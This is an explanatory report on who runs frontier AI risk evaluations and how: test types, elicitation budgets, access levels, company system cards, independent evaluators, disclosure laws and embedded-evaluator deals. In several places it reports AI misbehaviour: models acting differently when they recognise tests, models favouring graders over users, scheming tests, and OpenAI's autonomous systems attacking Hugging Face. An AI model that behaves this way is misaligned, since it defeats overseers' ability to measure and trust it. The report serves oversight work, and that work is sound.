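# Who evaluates frontier AI risks, country by country

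## What a frontier AI risk evaluation is and who can run one

A frontier AI risk evaluation tests whether a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time, could do serious harm or help someone do it. The usual concerns are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that escape human control. The companies that build the models run these evaluations, as do government institutes, non-profits, specialist firms and universities in several countries. Companies and governments base decisions about releasing a model partly on the results, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written for governments.

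The field is young. In 2023 Toby Shevlane and colleagues proposed a framework for evaluating extreme risks, and in 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues turned it into tests of how well models can hack, copy themselves and reason about themselves. *FUSE* (2026), a later framework for such tests, lists both papers among its closest predecessors.

### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do, or help someone do, at full effort and without restrictions. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get past the model's protections, such as its training to refuse harmful requests and the filters that screen its inputs and outputs. The two can give opposite impressions of a model's risk, because a model may be very good at exploiting software flaws but refuse nearly every request to do so. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK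 AISI) treats safeguards and capabilities as separate test areas.

Evaluators also test behavioural tendencies, or propensities, which are what a model does of its own accord when it has the chance to misbehave. In July 2026, for example, the specialist evaluator Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage (*Scheming research*). A particular weakness of these tests is that a model may recognise them and behave differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recounts that Apollo concluded its results for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment, because the model so often remarked that it was probably in a test.

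An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard score, which developers use to compare models at programming, mathematics and so on. Dangerous-capability evaluation overlaps with ordinary benchmarking, because evaluators use benchmarks too. A capability counts as "dangerous" under a threat model, an account of who would use it, against whom and how.

In cyber, evaluators test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. In biology and chemistry, they test capabilities close to the harmful act: expert knowledge, writing laboratory protocols, and working out why an experiment failed. Some also run uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. In one UK AISI study, the odds that a non-expert wrote a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times higher with a model. Autonomy tests cover long tasks without human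 help, including AI research and copying a model to new machines. They overlap with tests for loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help a criminal with little training break into a medium-sized company. This is the risk scenario. The task and numbers below are invented.

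To test safely whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, evaluators build a small simulated network, leave a flaw in one server and put a file containing a secret string behind it. If the model returns the string, it has broken in. Security trainers use the same format for people and call it capture-the-flag. An evaluation suite contains many such tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 71 of them.

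A human baseline, such as the three hours a skilled professional might need for the task, makes the score meaningful. The baseline is often estimated rather than measured, as with UK AISI's cyber tasks, where experts judge how long a person would take.

The next step is elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best performance. The evaluator gives the model instructions, a command line, and software that lets it act, see the result and act again. The evaluator also decides how many attempts the model gets and how much computing each may use. Computing is usually measured in tokens, the word fragments that the model reads or writes. Here the evaluator allows 20 attempts of up to 50 million tokens each, and records how many tokens each successful attempt had used when it found the string. The same runs therefore also give the score at every smaller token budget. McFadyen and colleagues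 draw their curves this way too.

| Token budget per attempt | Successes in 20 attempts | Success rate of one attempt | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 10 million | 3 | 15% | 80% |
| 50 million | 6 | 30% | 97% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − p)^10, where p is the success rate of one attempt, assuming the attempts are independent. So an evaluator could truthfully report 5% or 97% for the same model on the same task. The last column is the relevant figure if an attacker can retry undetected, but not if the first failure sets off an alarm. Twenty attempts is also a small sample, so one success in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 25%.

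Evaluators also choose between one long attempt and many short ones. Twenty-five attempts of 2 million tokens use as much computing as one of 50 million. At a 5% success rate each, at least one of the short attempts would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the long one. But some tasks need a long chain of steps that no short attempt can finish. One of UK AISI's simulated network attacks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it on fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who capped each attempt at 2 million tokens would have recorded no successes, however many attempts they ran.

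The 5% and 30% in the table come from UK AISI's illustration of how much a budget might change a score. The measured effects are smaller. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, joint work with the security firm Irregular from March 2026, found that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so most of the expense comes from running many tasks many times.

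A larger budget does not help on every task, though. McFadyen and colleagues found that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised scores on a set of hard mathematics problems by about 12 percentage points, although the set had only 12 problems and results varied widely between models. On a software engineering set, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points. Results are mixed even on a single public set of cyber tasks, Cybench. Success rose with budget in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), while *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a negligible gain for one model. The age of the models may explain part of this difference, since UK AISI and Irregular found that newer models make better use of large budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* also found no meaningful improvement from larger budgets on a defensive security benchmark.

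Elicitation also includes the feedback a model gets during a test. On a set of difficult expert questions, repeated submissions raised the model's score by 25 points when McFadyen and colleagues told it whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they did not. Hackers generally find out whether a break-in worked, so testing with feedback is probably the realistic choice for cyber tasks.

Evaluators sometimes deliberately set a low token budget. For some of its trend measurements, UK AISI caps attempts at 2.5 million tokens. The institute knows this understates what models can do, but without the cap, recent models succeed too often for it to calculate the trend. Capped results are reasonable for comparing models with each other but a poor basis for declaring one safe.

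Scoring is simple when the model has to find a secret string. Laboratory protocols need a marking scheme instead. UK AISI has an AI judge grade them from 1 to 10, counts anything below 5 as missing an essential component, and has checked selected protocols in a laboratory.

The last step is judgement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that in risk-management standards, "risk evaluation" means comparing a risk with criteria set in advance and deciding whether to accept it. AI researchers use "evaluation" for the test that comes before that decision. Suppose the developer of the invented model had promised extra protections for any model that solves three-hour tasks more than 20% of the time. The model stays below that threshold with a budget of 2 million tokens but exceeds it with 50 million. Someone has to choose the threshold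 and the budget, and Bengio and colleagues note that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

A success is also stronger evidence than a failure. A model that finds the string can do the task, but when a model fails, the evaluator may not have tried hard enough. The *Singapore Consensus* therefore treats the worst behaviour found in testing as only a lower bound on the worst that could happen. It asks evaluators to report the version of the system, the environment, the task, the elicitation procedure, the criteria for success and the assumptions that link the result to a risk. Anyone in another country would need all of these details to rely on a result instead of repeating the test.

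### The ladder of access

A frontier AI risk evaluation requires access to the model, and evaluators get very different amounts of it. The table below follows *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What the evaluator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Query the released product | How the product behaves; its safeguards may hide what the model can do |
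| Early access | Query the model before release | Dangers that the developer can still act on |
| Safeguards off | Query a version that does not refuse, with the filters disabled | What the model could do for someone who got past the protections |
| View of the reasoning | Read the model's raw intermediate steps | Whether a failure was inability, refusal or holding back |
| Partial view of the internals | See the probabilities behind each word; retrain the model on chosen data | Hidden abilities that further training brings out |
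| Weights or equivalent | Inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Abilities and behaviour that questioning alone misses |

Charnock and colleagues classify early access, access with safeguards turned off, and access to the model's reasoning all as "black-box", because the evaluator still only sends text in and reads text out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations.

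An evaluator's level of access to a model determines what it can find. If a university group asks the public version of a model for help with a pathogen and the model refuses, the group learns something about the safeguards but almost nothing about the capability. Testing the capability requires a version that does not refuse, which only the developer can supply. Evaluators also need the developer's cooperation to test a model before deployment, and they must negotiate access to its raw reasoning. For a pilot exercise in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let the non-profit METR read the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

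Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so an outsider with enough hardware can get the fullest level of access without asking permission. But these models trail the best closed ones, by an estimated 3 to 12 months according to the *Singapore Consensus*.

The time evaluators get with a model matters about as much as the depth of their access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In so short a time, evaluators can do little more than run the tests they already have.

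Some questions cannot be answered by testing the finished model alone. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the worst loss-of-control risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that many risks depend as much on the monitoring around a model as on the model itself. It proposes placing outside evaluators within the company. Anthropic started giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot. OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR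 could publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Who produces evaluations

Developers have the most access to their own models by default. They can test a model at any point in training, for as long as they like, but they have a commercial interest in the results.

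Independent organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, have less of that conflict but need the developer's consent. OpenAI has given outside evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*, and it decides whom to invite.

Government institutes test models for the state, and may know more than companies do about what real attackers lack. They have also often relied on developers' goodwill. The remaining group is universities and state-backed laboratories, including Shanghai AI Lab in China, which naturally work with public interfaces and open-weight models. The groups overlap a good deal. The UK AISI study on token budgets has five authors, two of whom also list a university, one Oxford and the other Harvard.

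The government institutes date back to the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit's declaration stated that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". The UK set up its AI Safety Institute the same year and has tested frontier models since that November. It renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States announced its own institute the week of the summit and placed it in the Commerce Department, where its successor is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Other governments then set up institutes, and in 2024, the year of the Seoul summit, several of the new institutes formed an international network to run tests together.

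## Evaluations by the companies that build the models

Developers run much of the evaluation of frontier AI risks themselves. Their share is probably largest for the most capable closed models, which outsiders can test before release only by invitation, though nobody seems to have counted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house for the two Claude models it released in September 2026.

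A company first publishes a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangers the company will watch for, sets capability thresholds and commits it to extra protections once a model crosses one. Its own staff then test each new model against the thresholds. When it releases the model, the company publishes a system card, a long document describing the tests, the results and the company's conclusions.

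METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and around the Seoul summit in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish one. Four more have joined since. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven say they intend to draw out a model's full capabilities when testing it.

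### One system card, from threshold to verdict

Anthropic's September card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different protections. Anyone can use Fable, whose filters block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters, and only vetted people and organisations can access it directly.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

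Because refusals lower the scores, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model without refusal training for several CB-1 tests and most of the sessions with experts. This contradicts an earlier passage in the card, according to which every evaluation in the chapter used the final version.

| Test | Level that Anthropic treats as notable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks on acquiring a pathogen | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
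| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA fragments that get past suppliers' screening | All 5 criteria for all 10 pathogens | All 5 criteria for 1 pathogen |
| Biology experts' rating of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | None given; 4 means a world-leading expert | Median of 2 |

Anthropic puts little weight on the DNA test and plans to drop it, because the automatic marking can pass designs that would never produce a working virus and reject others that might. The score of 0.81 is only just above the threshold, but this mattered little because Anthropic had already decided to treat earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution, and it did the same with this one.

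The CB-2 decision was harder and relied much more on exercises with people. In one, two chemistry experts found the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a score of zero. In another, five teams, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

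This seems to be limited evidence that the model can replace specialist knowledge, which is what CB-2 is about, because the exercise had only five teams and its specialists were not the world-leading ones in the definition. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2 because of its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, bad calibration and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic still restricted access to some advanced biology research, as it had for the previous Mythos model.

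It is hard to see what score would have changed this verdict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same complaint about the card for the next version, released in November. He agrees that the model is below CB-2 but asks what kind of higher number would have put it above.

The threshold for automated AI research is more quantitative. Anthropic asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress, and whether the model is close to replacing its researchers. For Mythos 5.1 it answered no to both, and METR's outside testing was consistent with that. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that AI was speeding up the company's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either, which Mowshowitz disputes. METR's central estimate is just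 below the doubling in the September card and its upper estimate is well above it, so whether the threshold has been crossed depends on how cautious Anthropic wants to be.

Anthropic had also recently revised the thresholds for AI research and for new weapons. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on each change.

### What each company publishes

The table shows which risks each company's framework covered in December 2025, according to METR.

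| Developer | Country | Risks in its published framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; automated AI research |
| OpenAI | United States | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom and United States | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
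| Meta | United States | Chemical and biological weapons; cyber |
| xAI | United States | Malicious use, including weapons and cyber; loss of control |
| Mistral | France | No published framework |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance | China | No published framework |

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the most detail. Besides the biology results, Anthropic's September card gives results on four cyber tests and a long assessment of how the model behaves when it has the chance to mislead people or evade oversight. The main gap is in the evidence on how far those behavioural results can be trusted. Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the November card gives little or no estimate of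 how that awareness changes the model's behaviour.

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, in each of its three risk areas. A model at the High level must have strong protections before release, and one at the Critical level must also have them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra. It released GPT-6 Astra in September as its first model at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, this means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

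The published evidence for the rating combines test scores with expert-led testing. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of exploiting software flaws. A perfect score can't show how much more the model could do. The expert-led testing is more informative because the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

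GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded Astra in November, was again rated Critical for cyber and High for biology and chemistry. It was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public at the High level for AI self-improvement, according to the system card as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate pages for the tests behind these ratings and for "additional informational assessments".

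Outsiders cannot repeat some of OpenAI's tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. Keeping the results private ensures that the model has not seen the answers in training, but it also means that readers cannot check the score.

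Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It publishes a separate report on these levels for its main models. In the November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company concluded that the model had reached none of them.

Meta defines its thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out a specific catastrophic scenario. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that compares model cards, includes those for Meta's recent Muse Spark models. But in December 2025, Meta's framework did not cover loss of control or automated AI research, so it did not commit Meta to reporting results on either.

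xAI relies more on benchmarks than most of the others. Its card for Grok 4, in August 2025, gave scores on public question sets in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Other people can repeat such tests fairly easily, but a model that answers questions well may still be of little help to a novice in a laboratory, and the card had no uplift study to settle that.

Mistral was among the sixteen companies at Seoul, but it had published no framework by December 2025, and its releases have mostly come with ordinary performance benchmarks. It has signed the EU's code of practice, under which companies give their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office, so it may have done some risk evaluation that has not been made public.

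### The Chinese developers

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments that closely follow the Seoul ones, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. An industry alliance under the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank and testing body, organised the commitments. A slightly expanded version followed in July 2025, but DeepSeek was not among the signatories. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had also signed the Seoul commitments. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

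At the end of 2025, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance had published no thresholds for judging the results of dangerous-capability tests. Their technical reports mainly covered performance in programming, mathematics and reasoning. The companies may well have tested for more than they published, but foreign governments and customers could not have relied on unpublished results.

Two changes in 2026 suggest that Chinese developers have begun to act on these risks. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and Moonshot limited what its Kimi models will do in offensive cyber work. Staging matters more for a company that gives away its models' parameters than for one that sells access, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Limits on use are weaker when parameters are public, because people who run their own copy can train the refusals out of it. An outsider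 would also need the capability results behind these protections to judge whether they fit the danger.

The lack of company results matters less for open-weight models than it would for closed ones, because others can do the testing. Shanghai AI Lab and the safety organisation Concordia AI, for example, have published risk assessments of several Chinese models.

### How much the frameworks commit companies to

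In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded all twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives a score, supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each company on each criterion, so companies can check any judgement they disagree with.

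Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company that matched its best competitor on each criterion would get 54%.

| Area | Median | Score with every competitor's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks, such as protections | 21% | 54% |
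| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The top score in analysis and evaluation, the area closest to testing, is lower than in any other area. No company scored 25% or more on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. That fits the CB-2 verdict above, where Anthropic had plenty of data but no agreed number to compare it with. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet listed.

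Several frameworks leave the company room to decide later, using phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. Some measure risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The criteria check whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and the scoring involves judgement. The researchers acknowledge that industries with decades of practice are a demanding comparison for the AI industry, whose first framework dates from 2023. The 54% figure shows that each practice is feasible for at least one company, but not that any one company could adopt them all. Several companies have since revised their frameworks, so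 the ranking may be out of date.

### The American disclosure laws

Until recently all of this was voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, in the wording METR quotes. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and must also cover the company's internal use of its models.

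When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. In effect, the law requires a short version of the system card, but the developer still chooses the tests and thresholds.

A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law may even give companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a framework without specific commitments is hard to violate.

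New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in early December 2026 only California's law is in force.

### The conflict of interest

A developer that tests its own model chooses the tests, the thresholds, how much effort to put into testing and what to publish. It also decides whether the model has passed, after spending heavily to build it and usually with competitors close behind. This can affect the results even if nobody cheats, because a team that is short of time can stop testing once the scores look safe.

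The usual argument for having developers test their own models is that only they have the access and know-how to do it properly. This is largely true of access at present. Anthropic, for example, could observe how its own staff used Mythos 5.1. But developers decide who gets access, so the argument explains why they do most of the testing today without showing that they should. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to place outside evaluators within the company, which suggests that outsiders' lack of access is partly the developers' choice.

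The argument from know-how is weaker, at least in biology. Companies probably know best how to get the most out of their own models, but much of the expertise about weapons comes from outside the companies. Anthropic developed its long virology tasks with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and two other firms, and SecureBio also supplied the DNA-screening test. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics helped with tests for CB-2, and Frontier Design Group ran the crop-disease exercise with Anthropic.

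Companies do publish results that make them look bad. OpenAI gave its own model its highest cyber rating, and reported that before it adjusted the two GPT-6.2 models, they had become easier to persuade to drop their refusals. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after incidents in its cyber tests. Such findings are credible because the company had a reason to avoid them. But they harm the companies less than they might seem to, since both released the models with added protections.

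A favourable verdict, such as "below CB-2", deserves more doubt, and an outside check can improve it most. SecureBio had about two and a half weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading DNA screening when the separate biology filters were switched off. Versions with the full protections always refused, so the public would have had one working layer of defence instead of the intended two. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request on that test even without the filters.

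## Independent evaluators: non-profits, specialist firms and universities

SecureBio is one of a few organisations that test frontier models but neither build them nor belong to a government. Most specialise in one kind of risk.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests how much AI models can do on their own. In its best-known result, METR found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. It also tests the systems companies use to monitor their own AI agents. METR's *Updates* list two such exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Each took three weeks and revealed new weaknesses.

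Apollo Research, in London, tests models for deception and scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work with OpenAI, which found that during training, models can increasingly put the grader's preferences ahead of the user's request.

SecureBio covers biology, Irregular builds cyber tests, and Gray Swan mostly tests whether people can get past a model's protections. Transluce studies how models behave and investigates incidents. Epoch AI mainly tracks trends in AI, but it has also examined the biology tests developers rely on. It found that models had quickly reached the top of the scale on all the publicly described tests, and that the methods behind most of the others were too opaque to judge. University groups often contribute tests that others can run, such as Carnegie Mellon's ExploitBench.

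| Organisation | Base | Main sources of money | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | United States | Donations | Evaluations of new models; reviews of companies' risk reports |
| Apollo Research | United Kingdom | Early grants; also offers a monitoring product | Tests for scheming before release |
| SecureBio | United States | Donations; government contracts | Biology tests; reviews of companies' biology results |
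| Irregular | Israel and United States | Venture capital; clients | Simulated networks and other cyber tests |
| Gray Swan | United States | Investors; clients | Public scores for safeguards; attack contests |
| Transluce | United States | Donations | Studies of model behaviour; tools for other researchers |
| Epoch AI | United States | Donations | Benchmarks, data and critiques |
| Carnegie Mellon groups | United States | Research funding | Public benchmarks |

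Six of the eight evaluators are American, and none of the eight is based in the European Union or East Asia. SaferAI, in France, graded the companies' safety frameworks, but these are published documents, so grading them doesn't require access to a model.

Where evaluators are based affects which models they can test with the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023. Twelve were partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered Chinese open-weight models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and had no company involvement.

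### The terms of outside testing

Until recently, outside testing usually meant a developer inviting a team to test one model shortly before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) had tested both early versions of its o3 model and the versions it was about to launch. It added that it reports the testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Many readers therefore see an outside finding only in the developer's summary.

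Evaluators choose their own methods in this kind of work, according to OpenAI, but the contract determines what they see and what they can publish. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR first wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies. It wrote the public version only after the companies had approved the non-public information it could disclose.

Reviews of a company's own risk report follow similar rules. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) describes two such reviews in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 report. It received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 added a very small but not negligible risk of catastrophe from known weapons,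 and a low but quite uncertain risk from new ones. METR reviewed the section on misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's August report. In both cases Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage.

METR's review was harsh. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of the safeguards or the training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. Anthropic still removed nothing from the review, which is some evidence that it tolerates criticism. But a vetoed review would probably never become public, so readers can't tell from published reviews how often companies use a veto.

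Confidentiality also matters in practice because METR works with competing companies, and a leak could expose one company's secrets to another or to criminals. In two security incidents in 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced its own on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

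OpenAI's terms differ between the four evaluators. The most detailed accounts come from Apollo and from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares OpenAI's terms with Anthropic's terms for METR.

| Clause | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff, on an ongoing basis | Six Apollo staff for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks |
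| Information | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, records and documents for an agreed question; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague working on alignment | Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
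| Publication | METR does not need approval | Assessors publish their own reports, but Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove information in defined categories, and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| Disclosing the limits | METR can state what access it really had | Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions |
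| Payment | METR takes none | Transluce takes none; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |

The two companies' rules on publication are fairly similar. The biggest difference is who decides what to look at. An evaluator who can see most of what Anthropic's risk team sees may find a problem that nobody thought to ask about, while one who receives selected records can answer the agreed question well but is less likely to realize that a different question should have been asked.

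Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

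Apollo also cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. The restriction stops Apollo from publishing a mistaken remark as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that exists only in its employees' memories.

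A narrow scope has advantages, though, and evaluators themselves have asked for some narrowing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims by the developer. Apollo's pilot tests four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not reward models for undermining human control and that no model has tried to undermine it during internal use. Readers can tell whether a specific claim survived the test, which is harder with a general impression of a company's safety.

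OpenAI's assessors also have some freedom within their scope. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and can set its own priorities. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but, like NPR, concludes that the programme falls short of the original promise. Transluce likewise describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

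Goodfire least resembles an independent check. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to debug and monitor training, though it also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. Such work can make a model safer, but it gives the public or a foreign government little to rely on.

OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably its most serious restriction, given Apollo's argument about the risks of internal use. Transluce will test at least one such model and give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and a regulator would still have to ask OpenAI for the findings.

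### What redaction does to a finding

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's October 2026 assessment of AI research at the company, a broader right than the defined categories Anthropic announced that month. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR about much of the evidence behind its estimate.

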